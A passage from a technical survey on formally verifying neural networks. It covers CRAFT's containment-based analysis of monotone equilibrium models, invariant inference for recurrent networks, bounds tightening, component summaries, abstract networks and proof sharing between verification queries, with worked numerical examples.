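Two changes to the analysis avoid this problem. The first is to multiply two updates together before analysing them. The product rotates by 90° and scales by 0.81, so it maps upright squares to smaller upright squares, and a box analysis that takes two steps at a time converges. This applies Regehr's advice about groups of instructions, and it is again harder when a ReLU lies between the steps. The second is to use a domain with tilted shapes, such as zonotopes. A regular octagon centred at the origin is a zonotope. A 45° rotation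 maps it onto itself, and the shrinking then puts it strictly inside the original octagon.

Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, give a condition under which boxes are enough. Implicit networks include equilibrium models. The method treats the lower and upper bounds as the state of a second network, twice the size of the first. In its simplest form the condition on the weight matrix A is that every row i satisfies

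$$A_{ii} + \sum_{j\neq i} |A_{ij}| < 1.$$

The second network then has a unique fixed point, and an iteration that moves only part of the way at each step converges to it. The resulting box contains the first network's fixed point for every input in the region. The neuron with weight 0.5 meets the condition. The rotation does not, because both of its rows add up to 1.27. The theorem also allows rescaling the neurons first, but this lowers one row's total only by raising the other's. *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* (2022) explains the two guarantees separately. The iteration converges because the system is contracting, and the box is sound because the bounds account for which inputs push each neuron up and which push it down.

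### Containment without joins

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2023) presents CRAFT, a verifier for equilibrium models. It starts from the observation that an ordinary loop analysis doesn't compute what is needed to verify these models.

The ordinary analysis, which the paper calls Kleene iteration, joins each new set to the previous one because it has to cover every value that can occur at the top of the loop. Suppose the neuron s ← 0.5s + x receives the same x at every step, with x somewhere in [0.9, 1]. Its value converges to 2x, so the possible final values are [1.8, 2]. But the loop starts at 0, so any analysis that covers all the intermediate states, however precise its domain, has to return at least [0, 2]. An equilibrium model only uses the final value, so most of that interval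 is irrelevant to its output.

CRAFT drops the joins. It applies the transfer function g# of one step until the new set lies inside the previous one:

$$g^{\#}(S) \sqsubseteq S.$$

In the example, [1, 3] maps to [1.4, 2.5], which lies inside it, so all possible final values lie in [1.4, 2.5]. This holds even though the starting value 0 lies outside [1, 3], because the proof uses a run of the actual network that starts from some point in S. By soundness, that run stays inside g#(S) from the first step on. It converges to the network's fixed point, which also lies in g#(S) because that set is closed (it includes its boundary).

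This argument is valid only if the iteration is guaranteed to converge to the same fixed point from every starting point. For example, the layer s ← max(0, 2s − 1) has two fixed points, 0 and 1. The interval [0, 0.4] maps to [0, 0] and passes the test, but doesn't contain the fixed point at 1. An equilibrium model built on this layer could output either fixed point, depending on where its solver started.

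General equilibrium models come with no such guarantee. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that models trained on adversarial inputs need more steps to reach equilibrium, or even lose their fixed-point structure altogether. CRAFT therefore handles monotone equilibrium models (monDEQs), which Winston and Kolter introduced in 2020. A monDEQ finds the z that satisfies z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b), where the weights have the form

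$$W = (1-m)I - P^{\top}P + Q - Q^{\top}, \qquad m > 0.$$

Training can choose any P and Q, and there will still be exactly one fixed point for every input. However, applying the layer repeatedly may not find it, so monDEQs use solvers. The simpler one, forward-backward splitting, moves a fraction α of the way at each step:

$$s \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big((1-\alpha)s + \alpha(Ws + Ux + b)\big).$$

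It converges if α is small enough. Peaceman–Rachford splitting solves a linear system at each step and carries an auxiliary vector, but it converges for every positive α.

Once CRAFT has a set that passes the containment test, it keeps applying solver steps to make the set smaller. Each fixed point maps to itself, so a sound transfer function keeps every fixed point in the set, even if the new set doesn't lie inside the old one. It may not, because the transfer function for zonotopes is not monotone. The slope it uses for a ReLU depends on the input interval, so a smaller input set can give an output set that extends outside the earlier one.

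### A worked example in two dimensions

The paper's example has two inputs and two state variables, with m = 4 and α = 0.1. One solver step is

$$s_1 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5s_1 - 0.1s_2 + 0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2),$$
$$s_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(0.1s_1 + 0.5s_2 - 0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2),$$

and the model returns class 1 if s₁ − s₂ is positive at the fixed point. For the input (0.2, 0.5), the solver goes from (0, 0) to (0.07, 0.03), then to (0.102, 0.052), and approaches (0.1231, 0.0846). The difference is about 0.0385, so the answer is class 1. Applying the layer itself would never have settled, because from (0, 0) it alternates between (0.7, 0.3) and (0, 0).

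The task is to prove that class 1 wins whenever each input changes by at most 0.05, which is true. All the ReLUs have positive inputs in this region, so the fixed point is a linear function of the inputs. Solving for it gives s₁ − s₂ = (5x₁ − x₂)/13, which ranges from 0.015 to 0.062.

Müller and colleagues ran Kleene iteration with zonotopes, skipping the joins in the first two steps. The resulting interval for s₁ − s₂ contained 0, so the proof failed. CRAFT started with the same two steps but continued without joins, and its final interval was entirely above 0.

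Boxes converge on this example because both rows of W give −4 + 1 = −3 in Jafarpour and colleagues' condition. Without joins, they converge to [0.098, 0.148] for s₁ and [0.060, 0.110] for s₂. Subtracting these intervals gives [−0.012, 0.088], which includes zero and so doesn't prove that s₁ is larger than s₂. Subtracting the two update formulas first makes the proof work, because 0.4s₁ − 0.6s₂ + 0.2x₁ has a lower bound of 0.003 over the same box. Jafarpour and colleagues also found that box bounds on the outputs can be too conservative for classification, and introduced a relative variable for comparing classes.

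### The CH-Zonotope domain

Zonotopes are precise enough for larger models but hard to compare. Deciding exactly whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. An approximate test from 2019 solves a linear program whose running time grows roughly with the sixth power of the dimension. Zonotopes also accumulate noise symbols from one iteration to the next. Boxes are trivial to compare, but they lose too much precision.

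CRAFT's domain, the CH-Zonotope, adds a box to a zonotope:

$$\hat{s} = A\nu + \mathrm{diag}(b)\,\eta + a, \qquad \nu_i, \eta_i \in [-1,1].$$

Here a is the centre, the columns of A are the directions of the zonotope's errors, and b holds a separate error for each coordinate. The error from a ReLU goes into b. The next affine layer mixes the coordinates, so the analysis has to turn these errors into new columns of A.

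To stop A from growing, CRAFT regularly replaces its k columns with p new ones that form a basis. It writes each old column as a combination of the new directions, then adds up the absolute values of the coefficients for each direction. For example, errors along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) become an error of 1.5 along each axis. This enlarges the set from a hexagon of area 8 to a square of area 9, so the step loses some precision. CRAFT picks the directions by principal component analysis of the old columns, which gave the tightest results in earlier work.

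With an invertible A, the containment test takes about p³ operations. A set with A′, b′ and a′ lies inside the set with A, b and a if, in every row,

$$|A^{-1}A'|\mathbf{1} + \big|A^{-1}\mathrm{diag}\big(\max(0, |a'-a| + b' - b)\big)\big|\mathbf{1} \le 1.$$

The first term measures the inner set's errors in the outer set's directions. The second adds the part of the centre shift and the inner box that the outer box does not cover. The test is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes rejects a set that does lie inside.

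In the rotation example, starting from an upright square, the first term is 1.27 after one step and the test fails. After two steps it is 0.81 and the test passes. CRAFT can use the two-step result because it keeps the ten most recent simplified sets and compares each new set with all of them. A separate theorem shows that containment after several steps is as good as containment after one.

CRAFT also enlarges its sets before testing them. For the neuron s ← 0.5s + x, a sequence that grows towards its limit from below, such as [0, 1], [0, 1.5], [0, 1.75], never passes a containment test, whereas a set somewhat larger than the limit shrinks and passes at once. Müller and colleagues distinguish this from widening, which is meant to end a sequence of growing sets. The sets in CRAFT need not be growing, and often neither of two successive sets contains the other.

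### What CRAFT proved

The experiments used the first 100 test images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The best earlier method, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, used semidefinite programming and could not handle more than 87 state neurons. The table compares the two methods on MNIST. The third column gives the number of images that an attack failed to make the network misclassify, which is the most any verifier could certify. Times are averages per correctly classified image.

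| State neurons | Largest change per pixel | Withstood attack | Certified by semidefinite method | Certified by CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 98 | 98 (401.5 s) | 98 (0.97 s) |
| 40 | 0.02 | 95 | 88 (357.7 s) | 94 (8.82 s) |
| 40 | 0.05 | 70 | 18 (196.4 s) | 36 (17.19 s) |
| 40 | 0.07 | 29 | 5 (121.0 s) | 8 (21.25 s) |
| 87 | 0.01 | 99 | 98 (1388.1 s) | 99 (1.40 s) |
| 87 | 0.02 | 98 | 92 (1186.8 s) | 98 (2.66 s) |
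| 87 | 0.05 | 75 | 24 (599.9 s) | 30 (15.75 s) |
| 87 | 0.07 | 42 | 5 (387.6 s) | 5 (14.53 s) |

CRAFT was faster in each of these cases, by a factor of about 6 to nearly 1,000. For changes of 0.05, about half of the images that withstood attack remained uncertified, and nobody knows how many of those are vulnerable. CRAFT certified a larger share of images on convolutional models, despite their size. It certified 68 of the 80 MNIST images that withstood attack on a model with 648 state neurons, and 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 images (with changes of up to 2/255) on one with 800.

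The containment test succeeded on all 100 images for every model in these experiments, but success was not guaranteed. Müller and colleagues explain that the sets may fail to contract even if the analysis is exact, and that an inexact analysis may diverge even when the network converges. The implementation aborts once a set is 10⁹ wide in any direction.

They also removed parts of CRAFT one at a time, on the 87-neuron model with changes of 0.05. The full version certified 30 images. With plain boxes, it found a sound set for every image but certified none. Without the deliberate enlargement, it found a sound set for only 50 images and certified 9. When each tightened set also had to lie inside its predecessor, it again certified none, because only rather loose sets meet that requirement.

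One variant, which used forward-backward splitting throughout, certified 26 images, but these certifications weren't valid proofs. Its sets passed the containment test only when α was above 0.0125, and theory guarantees that the solver converges only below that value. The theorem therefore didn't apply, even though the test had succeeded. CRAFT avoids this by using Peaceman–Rachford splitting until the test succeeds, and then forward-backward splitting to tighten the result.

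In another experiment, CRAFT analysed a monDEQ trained to replace a lookup table for horizontal collision avoidance between aircraft. By splitting the input space into regions, it certified the recommendation on 82.8% of the relevant space. Most of the rest lay along boundaries between recommendations, where no certificate is possible. But one small uncertified pocket, which an engineer would want to examine, was surrounded by inputs for which the model provably recommends a strong right turn.

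The method also applies outside neural networks, for example to Householder's method for square roots, which repeats an update until the error is small. For inputs in [16, 20], the exact roots lie in [4, 4.472]. CRAFT gave [3.983, 4.493] and Kleene iteration gave [3.738, 4.520]. For inputs in [16, 25], the exact roots lie in [4, 5]. CRAFT gave [3.887, 5.104] and Kleene iteration gave [0, ∞).

These intervals cover the mathematical fixed points. A real program stops slightly before reaching them, so Müller and colleagues bounded the remaining error and widened the first interval to [3.982, 4.495]. Their certificates for monDEQs hold for the exact fixed point, with no allowance for this error. The solver can get arbitrarily close to that point, but if it stops too early, it could still return a different class when two scores are nearly equal.

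According to Müller and colleagues, Wei and Kolter restricted the weights of equilibrium models further in 2022 so that boxes would be precise enough, which permits larger models but doesn't help with an already-trained monDEQ. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) uses a statistical approach that runs the model many times on noisy copies of an input. Such guarantees hold with high probability and apply to the smoothed model, which is a different classifier from the original.

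### Invariants for recurrent networks

Recurrent networks usually don't converge to a fixed point, because a new input arrives at every step. A verifier therefore has to account for every state the network can reach, not just the final values. Most verifiers unroll the network, even though this lets errors build up.

Lin and Hong (2026) measured this effect in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. They unrolled networks that read an image as a sequence of strips, bounded each neuron with linear functions, and increased the permitted change to the input until the proof failed. Then they split selected neurons into a negative and a positive case. A ReLU is exactly linear within each case, and proving both cases proves the original claim. With 64 hidden ReLU neurons and 8 steps, splitting recovered the proof for 32 of 50 CIFAR-10 images. With 32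 steps, it recovered only 12. For tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that stays curved within each case, the number fell from 30 with 8 steps to 4 with 32. Lin and Hong limited the number of splits, which therefore removed a smaller share of the error in longer sequences. They used the first 50 images of the test set and note that retraining the networks could change the numbers.

Splitting an early neuron helps more than splitting a late one, because the early neuron's error passes through every later step. Lin and Hong therefore rank neurons by their estimated influence on the output and split the most influential ones in chronological order. Ryou, Chen and colleagues had earlier improved the bounds on the recurrent update itself in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). They used gradient descent to tune the bounds for the property to be proved, and they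 certified speech classifiers this way.

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid unrolling. Their toy network has one neuron with the update v ← max(0, v + x), where v starts at 0 and x lies in [−3, 3]. If x is always 3, v grows without limit, so no bounded interval is an invariant of this loop. A bound that depends on time does work. Let ṽ be the value in memory at the start of step t. Then

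$$\tilde{v} \le 3(t-1).$$

The value at the start of step t is at most 3(t − 1). This holds at t = 1, where both sides are 0. If it holds at step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for step t + 1. Over five steps, the output is therefore at most 3 × 5 = 15, so it stays below 16.

For a larger network, Jacoby and colleagues build a "snapshot network" by turning each memory unit into an ordinary input, adding an input for the time t, and limiting the memory inputs to the range that the invariant allows at time t. The resulting feedforward network has one more neuron than the original, whatever the number of steps. An existing verifier, Marabou, must first prove that the proposed invariant still holds after one step, and then that it implies the property. The search loosens the invariant if it cannot be proved, and tightens it if it holds but is too weak to imply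 the property. With a single memory unit, this is a binary search for the slope.

When several memory units feed one another, their bounds depend on each other. In one of the paper's examples, the bound 8(t − 1) for one unit is provable if a second unit stays at 0. But the second unit can grow, and if its bound rises to 2(t − 1), the proof for the first fails. (Jacoby and colleagues say this happens within three steps, but at the third step the new value is at most 3 + 16 + 4 = 23, below the 24 that the bound allows. The proof fails from the fourth step, where the limit on the new value is 33 and the bound allows only 32.) The tool therefore searches for the slopes of all the bounds together by solving a mixed integer linear program.

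The tests covered six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons, with two to eight memory units in each recurrent layer. Each query checked whether changing every input value by up to 0.01 could make the runner-up among 20 speakers outscore the winner after some number of steps between 2 and 20. The tool proved that this was impossible in 1,919 of 2,850 queries (67%), in a median time of 5.39 seconds, and left the other 931 undecided. Each proof rules out only the runner-up, and the unperturbed input was a fixed vector repeated at every step, unlike real speech. On a smaller network, the tool proved a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a verifier based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

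The tool generally proved fewer properties over longer sequences, because its bounds grow in proportion to time while the neurons' values usually don't. For the neuron s ← 0.5s + x, the best bound of the form α(t − 1) has α = 1, so after 19 updates it allows values up to 19, although s never exceeds 2. A constant bound would be much tighter here, but it would fail on the toy network whose values can grow forever. Jacoby and colleagues expected more expressive invariants to help, and they mention a 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues that finds polytope invariants by fixed-point analysis.

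### Tightening bounds in both directions

A verifier can also iterate on a network that has no loop. If it has computed an interval for every neuron and still cannot prove a property, it can assume the property is false, work backwards to narrow the intervals of earlier neurons, and then go forwards again with the narrower intervals. If any interval becomes empty, no input violates the property.

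Tsao's network from the previous section shows how much this can add. With x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [2, 3], boxes gave a₁ in [0, 0.2], a₂ in [1.6, 2.7] and an output o = −a₁ + 0.4a₂ of at least 0.44, which is too low to prove o ≥ 0.5. Suppose that o < 0.5. Since a₂ is at least 1.6, a₁ must be above 0.14, and since a₁ is at most 0.2, a₂ must be below 1.75. The bound on a₁ requires 0.8x₁ − 0.7x₂ > 0.14, and since x₂ is at least 2, x₁ must be above 1.925. The bound on a₂ requires 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ < 1.75, so x₁ must also be below 1.25. No x₁ satisfies both, so boxes now prove that o ≥ 0.5.

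One backward pass was enough here, but the passes can go on forever. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 1], a neuron's formula requires x₂ = x₁/2, and an assumption about the output requires x₁ = x₂/2. The only solution is x₁ = x₂ = 0. The first equation lowers the upper bound of x₂ to 1/2, the second lowers that of x₁ to 1/4, the first lowers that of x₂ to 1/8, and so on. The upper bounds never reach 0 in exact arithmetic, and in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic they stop changing only after more than a thousand halvings. Optimisation researchers call this procedure feasibility-based bounds tightening.

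This failure to terminate does not affect soundness, because every interval in the sequence is already sound. The verifier can stop once a pass improves the bounds by less than a set minimum, and it loses only precision. In a simple case like this one, it can instead solve for the limit directly. The largest upper bounds that satisfy u₂ ≤ u₁/2 and u₁ ≤ u₂/2 are both 0.

### Generating text one token at a time

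One could describe the possible texts of a language model by giving the set of tokens that may appear at each position. The argument that an analysis in this domain must end is based only on the definitions, not on experiments.

GPT-2 has 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An analysis can describe a collection of texts by giving the set of tokens that may appear at each position. These descriptions form a lattice, ordered by inclusion at each position, and the join of two descriptions takes the union of their sets at each position. If the analysis only adds tokens, each of the n = 1,024 sets can grow at most h = 50,257 times, so Kildall's limit of n · h allows at most 51,463,168 changes, while the number of possible texts has more than 4,800 digits.

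Until the window is full, the analysis doesn't need this bound, because each token depends only on earlier ones and a single pass from left to right covers everything. A loop arises when generation continues past 1,024 tokens by dropping the oldest token and shifting the rest along. The set of possible tokens at each position must then also include the set from the next position, and the analysis repeats until no set changes. It ends even if the model would generate text forever. At one second per change, the worst case would take about 20 months, but the analyst can reduce the maximum to about 103,000 changes by replacing any set of more than 100 tokens with "any token".

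Whether the result is informative depends on how the model chooses its tokens. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula used for attention weights, so every token has a positive probability. If the program samples from all of them, any token can follow any text. The exact answer at every generated position is then "any token", and a better domain could not improve on it.

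Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, so a single fixed prompt has only one possible text, and running the model is enough to find it. For a set of prompts, the transfer function must bound each token's score over all the texts the current sets allow. It can rule out a token only if some other token always scores higher. If token A scores in [2, 3], B in [1, 2.5] and C in [0, 1.5], the next position may hold A or B, but not C.

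Like a box, this domain doesn't track relations between positions. If the model writes either "New York" or "Los Angeles", the sets also allow "New Angeles", and the analysis has to bound the scores that would follow it. Looser bounds let more tokens into the next set, which loosens the bounds for the position after that. The sets can grow to include the whole vocabulary within a few positions unless the bounds on the model's layers are very tight.

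## Summarising a component and joining the summaries

The analyses described so far start at a network's inputs and must be rerun whenever the question changes. Program analysers avoid reanalysing a procedure by storing a summary of it, and an analyst can similarly summarise a neuron, a layer, a block of several layers or an attention head.

### Forms of summary

A single ReLU, y = max(0, x), with inputs in [−1, 1] is enough to compare the simpler forms. A box summary pairs an input interval with an output interval, here [−1, 1] with [0, 1]. Computing it takes one pass of interval arithmetic, and storing it takes two numbers per coordinate. Because it doesn't record how y depends on x, it still gives [0, 1] when x lies in [−1, −0.5], where y is always 0. An analyst can reuse it for any input set inside [−1, 1], but not for inputs outside that interval, such as 2.

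Linear bounds keep part of the relation between input and output. On [−1, 1] the neuron satisfies 0 ≤ y ≤ (x + 1)/2, so for inputs in [−1, −0.5] the bounds place the output in [0, 0.25]. These bounds also hold only on [−1, 1]. At x = 2, the upper bound is 1.5, but the neuron outputs 2. A block with n inputs and n outputs needs about 2n² coefficients, and computing them takes a backward substitution through the block.

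*Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhong, Ta and colleagues, 2021) used such summaries to shorten DeepPoly's backward substitution. Its tool, BBPoly, cuts the network into blocks and stores linear bounds for each, so later substitutions cross a whole block in one step. BBPoly analysed networks of up to a million neurons in about an hour or less per image, whereas DeepPoly took around 40 hours for one image on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier.

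The shortcut loses some precision. In their example, a block ends with s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are ReLU outputs in [0, 2]. A later output is at most s + d/2 + 2, which equals 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2. The output's true maximum is 5. Substituting layer by layer combines the h₂ terms before replacing h₂ with a bound, and gives an upper bound of 5.5. The stored summary has already replaced h₂ with its upper function in the bound on s and with its lower function in the bound on d, so the h₂ terms no longer combine and the upper bound is 6.

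A Lipschitz constant is a much smaller summary. It is a number ℓ such that |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ℓ|x − x′| for all inputs x and x′, and for a ReLU it is 1. An analyst can reuse it for any input, but only together with a known output, because it bounds only how much outputs differ. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives an example in which a network's outputs lie in [1, 8] for a square of inputs, and ℓ is 100. If the square grows by 0.01 on every side, each new input is within 0.02 of an old one, so its output differs by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2 and lies in [−1, 10]. This proves the larger square safe if the safe range is [−10, 10].

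The constant leaves out the direction of the change, since x and −x both have ℓ = 1. The constants multiply along a chain of blocks, so three blocks with a constant of 10 each give a bound of 1,000. *BlockCert* (2025) uses such products to combine the errors of separate transformer blocks, but for real models it assumes the constants instead of proving them.

### A smaller network that covers the original

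An analyst can also summarise a block by building a smaller network whose possible outputs always include the original's. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020) does this for ReLU networks by merging neurons and replacing each weight with an interval. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) extends the construction to other abstract domains for the weights and to other activation functions (the nonlinear functions that neurons apply).

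Their example reuses the two neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), now with three outputs: y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ and y₃ = h₂. Merging the two neurons gives a neuron h whose incoming weight may be any number in [−1, 1]. Because h stands for two neurons, its outgoing weights have to double, so the weight to y₁ becomes 2 and those to y₂ and y₃ may be anything in [0, 2]. For a given x, the abstract network outputs the set of all results that some choice of weights produces.

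For x = 1, the original network outputs (1, 1, 0). The abstract network can produce this with an incoming weight of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 2, 2 and 0. It can also produce (2, 2, 2), which the original network never outputs because y₁ always equals y₂ + y₃ in the original.

To see when this is sound, suppose n merged neurons output v₁, …, vₙ, and the new neuron outputs their mean. A neuron in the next layer needs the sum of the wᵢvᵢ. The merged neuron supplies n·w̄ times the mean, which is the right amount if

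$$\bar{w} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i v_i}.$$

If none of the vᵢ is negative, w̄ is a weighted average of the wᵢ, so the interval of merged weights contains it. If all the vᵢ are zero, any weight works. With mixed signs, w̄ can fall outside the interval. For example, with a leaky ReLU that halves negative numbers instead of setting them to 0, the outputs for x = 1 become (0.5, 1, −0.5). No choice of weights in the merged network gives these outputs, because y₂ and y₃ are both non-negative multiples of the same h and so cannot have opposite signs.

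The merged neuron must also be able to output the mean. This requires an input, somewhere between the smallest and largest inputs of the merged neurons, at which the activation function equals the mean. A continuous function always has such an input, but a function that jumps may not. For example, suppose the activation function returns its input if that is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. When x = 1, the merged neuron outputs either 0 or 1, so y₁ is 0 or 2, but in the original network y₁ is 1.

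Sotoudeh and Thakur proved that the construction is sound if the activation function has non-negative outputs and the mean-value property. They also proved that if the function takes both positive and negative values, or lacks the mean-value property, the construction fails for some network, provided the weight domain is at least as precise as intervals. Analysts can handle negative outputs by shifting them. For example, the outputs of tanh are never below −1, so the analyst can add 1 to each and subtract the effect in the next layer, which takes at most one extra neuron per layer. The same repair would work for GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, whose minimum is about −0.17.

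The resulting network covers the original for every input. After a repair, it covers the original wherever the lower bound on the outputs holds. An analyst can reuse it for many questions, but merging neurons with very different weights makes the intervals wide. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons that behave alike on some sample inputs. Samples alone would not justify a proof, so it transfers a robustness proof back to the original network only if the clusters of neurons are tight enough. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) deletes some neurons and adds an interval for their contribution to the next layer. It records separate proofs that the small network covers the original and that the small network has the desired property, which others can check.

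### The chaining rule

Suppose block A's summary guarantees outputs in Q_A for inputs in P_A, and block B's summary guarantees outputs in Q_B for inputs in P_B. If Q_A lies inside P_B, the summaries compose:

$$x \in P_A \;\Rightarrow\; A(x) \in Q_A \subseteq P_B \;\Rightarrow\; B(A(x)) \in Q_B.$$

If A and B are the same block with the same summary, this condition is the previous section's test for a post-fixed point.

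Cheng and Yan apply the rule to networks that developers keep improving after a first safety proof. That proof produces one set per layer, S₁ to Sₙ, such that layer i + 1 maps Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁ and Sₙ lies inside the safe outputs. Further training changes all the weights slightly, but the old sets may still work, so the verifier checks whether each new layer still maps the previous layer's set into its own. Each check involves only one layer, and all the checks can run in parallel. In tests on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that follows a lane by camera, reusing stored results cut the time for a new proof to as little as 0.16% of the original.

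When one of the sets does not fit, a more precise analysis of that link may be enough. In an example of Cheng and Yan's, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and a neuron in the second layer computes

$$n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2n_1 + 2n_2 - n_3),$$

where n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂) and n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Boxes give [0, 12] for n₄, and the rest of the proof assumes this interval. Then the inputs grow to [−1, 1.1], boxes give [0, 12.4], and the link breaks. An exact solver finds that n₄ never exceeds 6.2, because n₁ and n₂ are never large at the same time, so the old proof still holds. Exact solvers are slow on whole networks, but here the solver has to handle only two layers. The verifier can also skip a set that causes trouble and check that two layers together map Sᵢ₋₁ into Sᵢ₊₁.

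Another option is to enlarge the set assumed for B, but B's outputs may then exceed the set assumed for the next block, C. Suppose B doubles its input and has the summary [0, 1] → [0, 2], while C computes ReLU(y − 1) and has the summary [0, 2] → [0, 1]. If A's outputs now reach 1.1, B's reach 2.2 and C's reach 1.2, so both exceed their stored sets. If the analyst had stored the looser set [0, 1.5] for C's output and proved the rest of the network safe for it, C's new outputs would still fit and nothing after C would need another proof. Cheng and Yan's procedure computes new sets layer by layer until one fits inside a stored set. In the worst case, it reaches the output and has redone the whole analysis.

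It also helps to split the input set and summarise a block separately on each piece, but the summaries, when merged, cover only the union of the pieces. For example, summaries for inputs in [0, 1] and [8, 9] do not cover the join of these intervals, [0, 9], because neither describes what the block does at 5.

### When a block cancels part of its input

Transformers and many image classifiers consist of residual blocks, which compute x + f(x). If f(x) = −0.5x, the block outputs 0.5x, which halves the width of any input interval. An analyst who adds a box summary of f to the interval for x gets a wider interval instead. For x in [−1, 1], f(x) lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the two intervals sum to [−1.5, 1.5]. This is 1.5 times as wide as the input interval because the addition treats x and f(x) as unrelated.

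*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) propagates zonotopes through the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 blocks. After 12 toy blocks, the true width is 0.5¹² ≈ 0.0002 times the original, but the computed width is 1.5¹² ≈ 130 times the original. The box summary of f is exact at every step, so a better analysis of f would not reduce the computed width. Lipschitz constants give the same factor of 1.5 per block, since x contributes 1 and f contributes 0.5 regardless of the sign of f.

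A linear summary of f avoids the problem. Its upper and lower functions are both −0.5x, and adding x gives 0.5x. Summarising the whole block instead of f also works here, even with boxes. Zhong and colleagues divide residual networks into such blocks, each containing the layers that compute f and the connection that carries x around them.

When f contains a ReLU, how much of the cancellation the analysis captures depends on how tightly it approximates the ReLU with linear functions. For f(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x) and x in [−1, 1], the true output range of the block x + f(x) is [−1, 0.5]. Bounding x and f(x) with separate boxes gives [−1.5, 1], and a zonotope gives [−1, 0.75]. Linear bounds give the exact range if the ReLU's lower bound has slope 1, and [−1, 1] if it has slope 0.

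### Reusing proofs between inputs

The second part of a network can serve as block B in the chaining rule. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) defines a template as a set at layer k that the remaining layers provably map entirely to the correct class. To verify a new set of inputs, the verifier propagates it to layer k and checks whether the result lies inside a template. If it does, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier continues to the output as usual, and the failed check adds time but doesn't reduce precision.

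Fischer and colleagues applied this to images in which an attacker may change any 2 × 2 patch of pixels arbitrarily. A 28 × 28 MNIST image has 729 possible patches, and each needs a proof. The template comes from a different kind of change, in which every pixel may vary by up to a small amount ε. At the input, neither set contains the other. But for one five-layer classifier, with ε = 0.1, 61.4% of the patch sets lay inside the corresponding ε set after the first layer, and 82.7% after the fifth. They suggest this is because networks tend to map similar images to similar values in later layers, and because the computed sets become looser from layer to layer, so one is more likely to contain another.

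The method propagates zonotopes but stores the templates as boxes, because checking whether a set lies inside a box takes only two comparisons per neuron. If the box around a zonotope is too large to verify, the method shrinks it until the proof succeeds. On a seven-layer MNIST network, one template at each of the second and third layers covered 94.1% of the patches and cut the time per image from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Splitting the image into quarters with a template for each raised the share to 95.0%, but the time rose to 3.49 seconds, longer than without reuse. The speed-up was between 1.2 and 2 times across the patch experiments, and between 1.6 and 2.9 times for small rotations combined with changes of contrast and brightness.

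The speed-up also depends on the template's layer. In a network of L layers, a match at layer k saves (L − k)/L of the work, so early templates save more, but fewer sets fit inside them. On the MNIST network, the speed-up was 1.08 with a template at layer 1, 1.83 at layer 2, 1.72 at layer 3 and 1.49 at layer 4.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, investigated when templates fail. A neuron whose sign is undecided in any set that a template covers is also undecided in the template. For example, if 20 sets each leave a different 10 of a layer's 200 neurons undecided, a template that covers them all leaves all 200 undecided and is probably too loose to verify. Das and colleagues measured the share of neurons whose sign stays decided across most of the sets. A high share is usually necessary for reuse but doesn't guarantee it. On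 CIFAR-10 networks without certified training, early layers had a high share, yet few sets fitted the templates.

Their tool, FastCert, tries templates on 200 sample queries per image, chooses the layers and the number of templates, and turns reuse off if it would not save time. They tested it on up to 750,000 queries per network, taken from attacks on a few pixels at a time. FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as always using one template at each of layers 2 and 3. Where reuse did not help, FastCert slowed verification by an average of 1.6%, compared with 10.1% for the fixed templates.

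The results depended heavily on training. FastCert made verification 2.10 times as fast on an MNIST network with certified training against patches. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the fixed templates matched practically nothing. In all these experiments, each template was used for only one image, so the savings come from running many verification queries on the same image. Fischer and colleagues also describe building templates from training images for use on new ones. This method merges the sets from similar images into a larger set, which must be verified separately before it can be used as a template.

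### Contracts for systems with learned components

Engineers use the same rule on larger systems in which a whole network is one component. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. In the simplest case, one proves that component M₁ has property P under assumption A, and that the rest of the system satisfies A. Together, these prove that the whole system has property P, without an analysis of all its combined states.

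Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle requires the speed to reach 0 within three seconds if the input signal is "red". A second contract must require the network that reads the camera image to output "red" when the light is red. This contract is harder to write because there is no formula for the set of images that show a red light.

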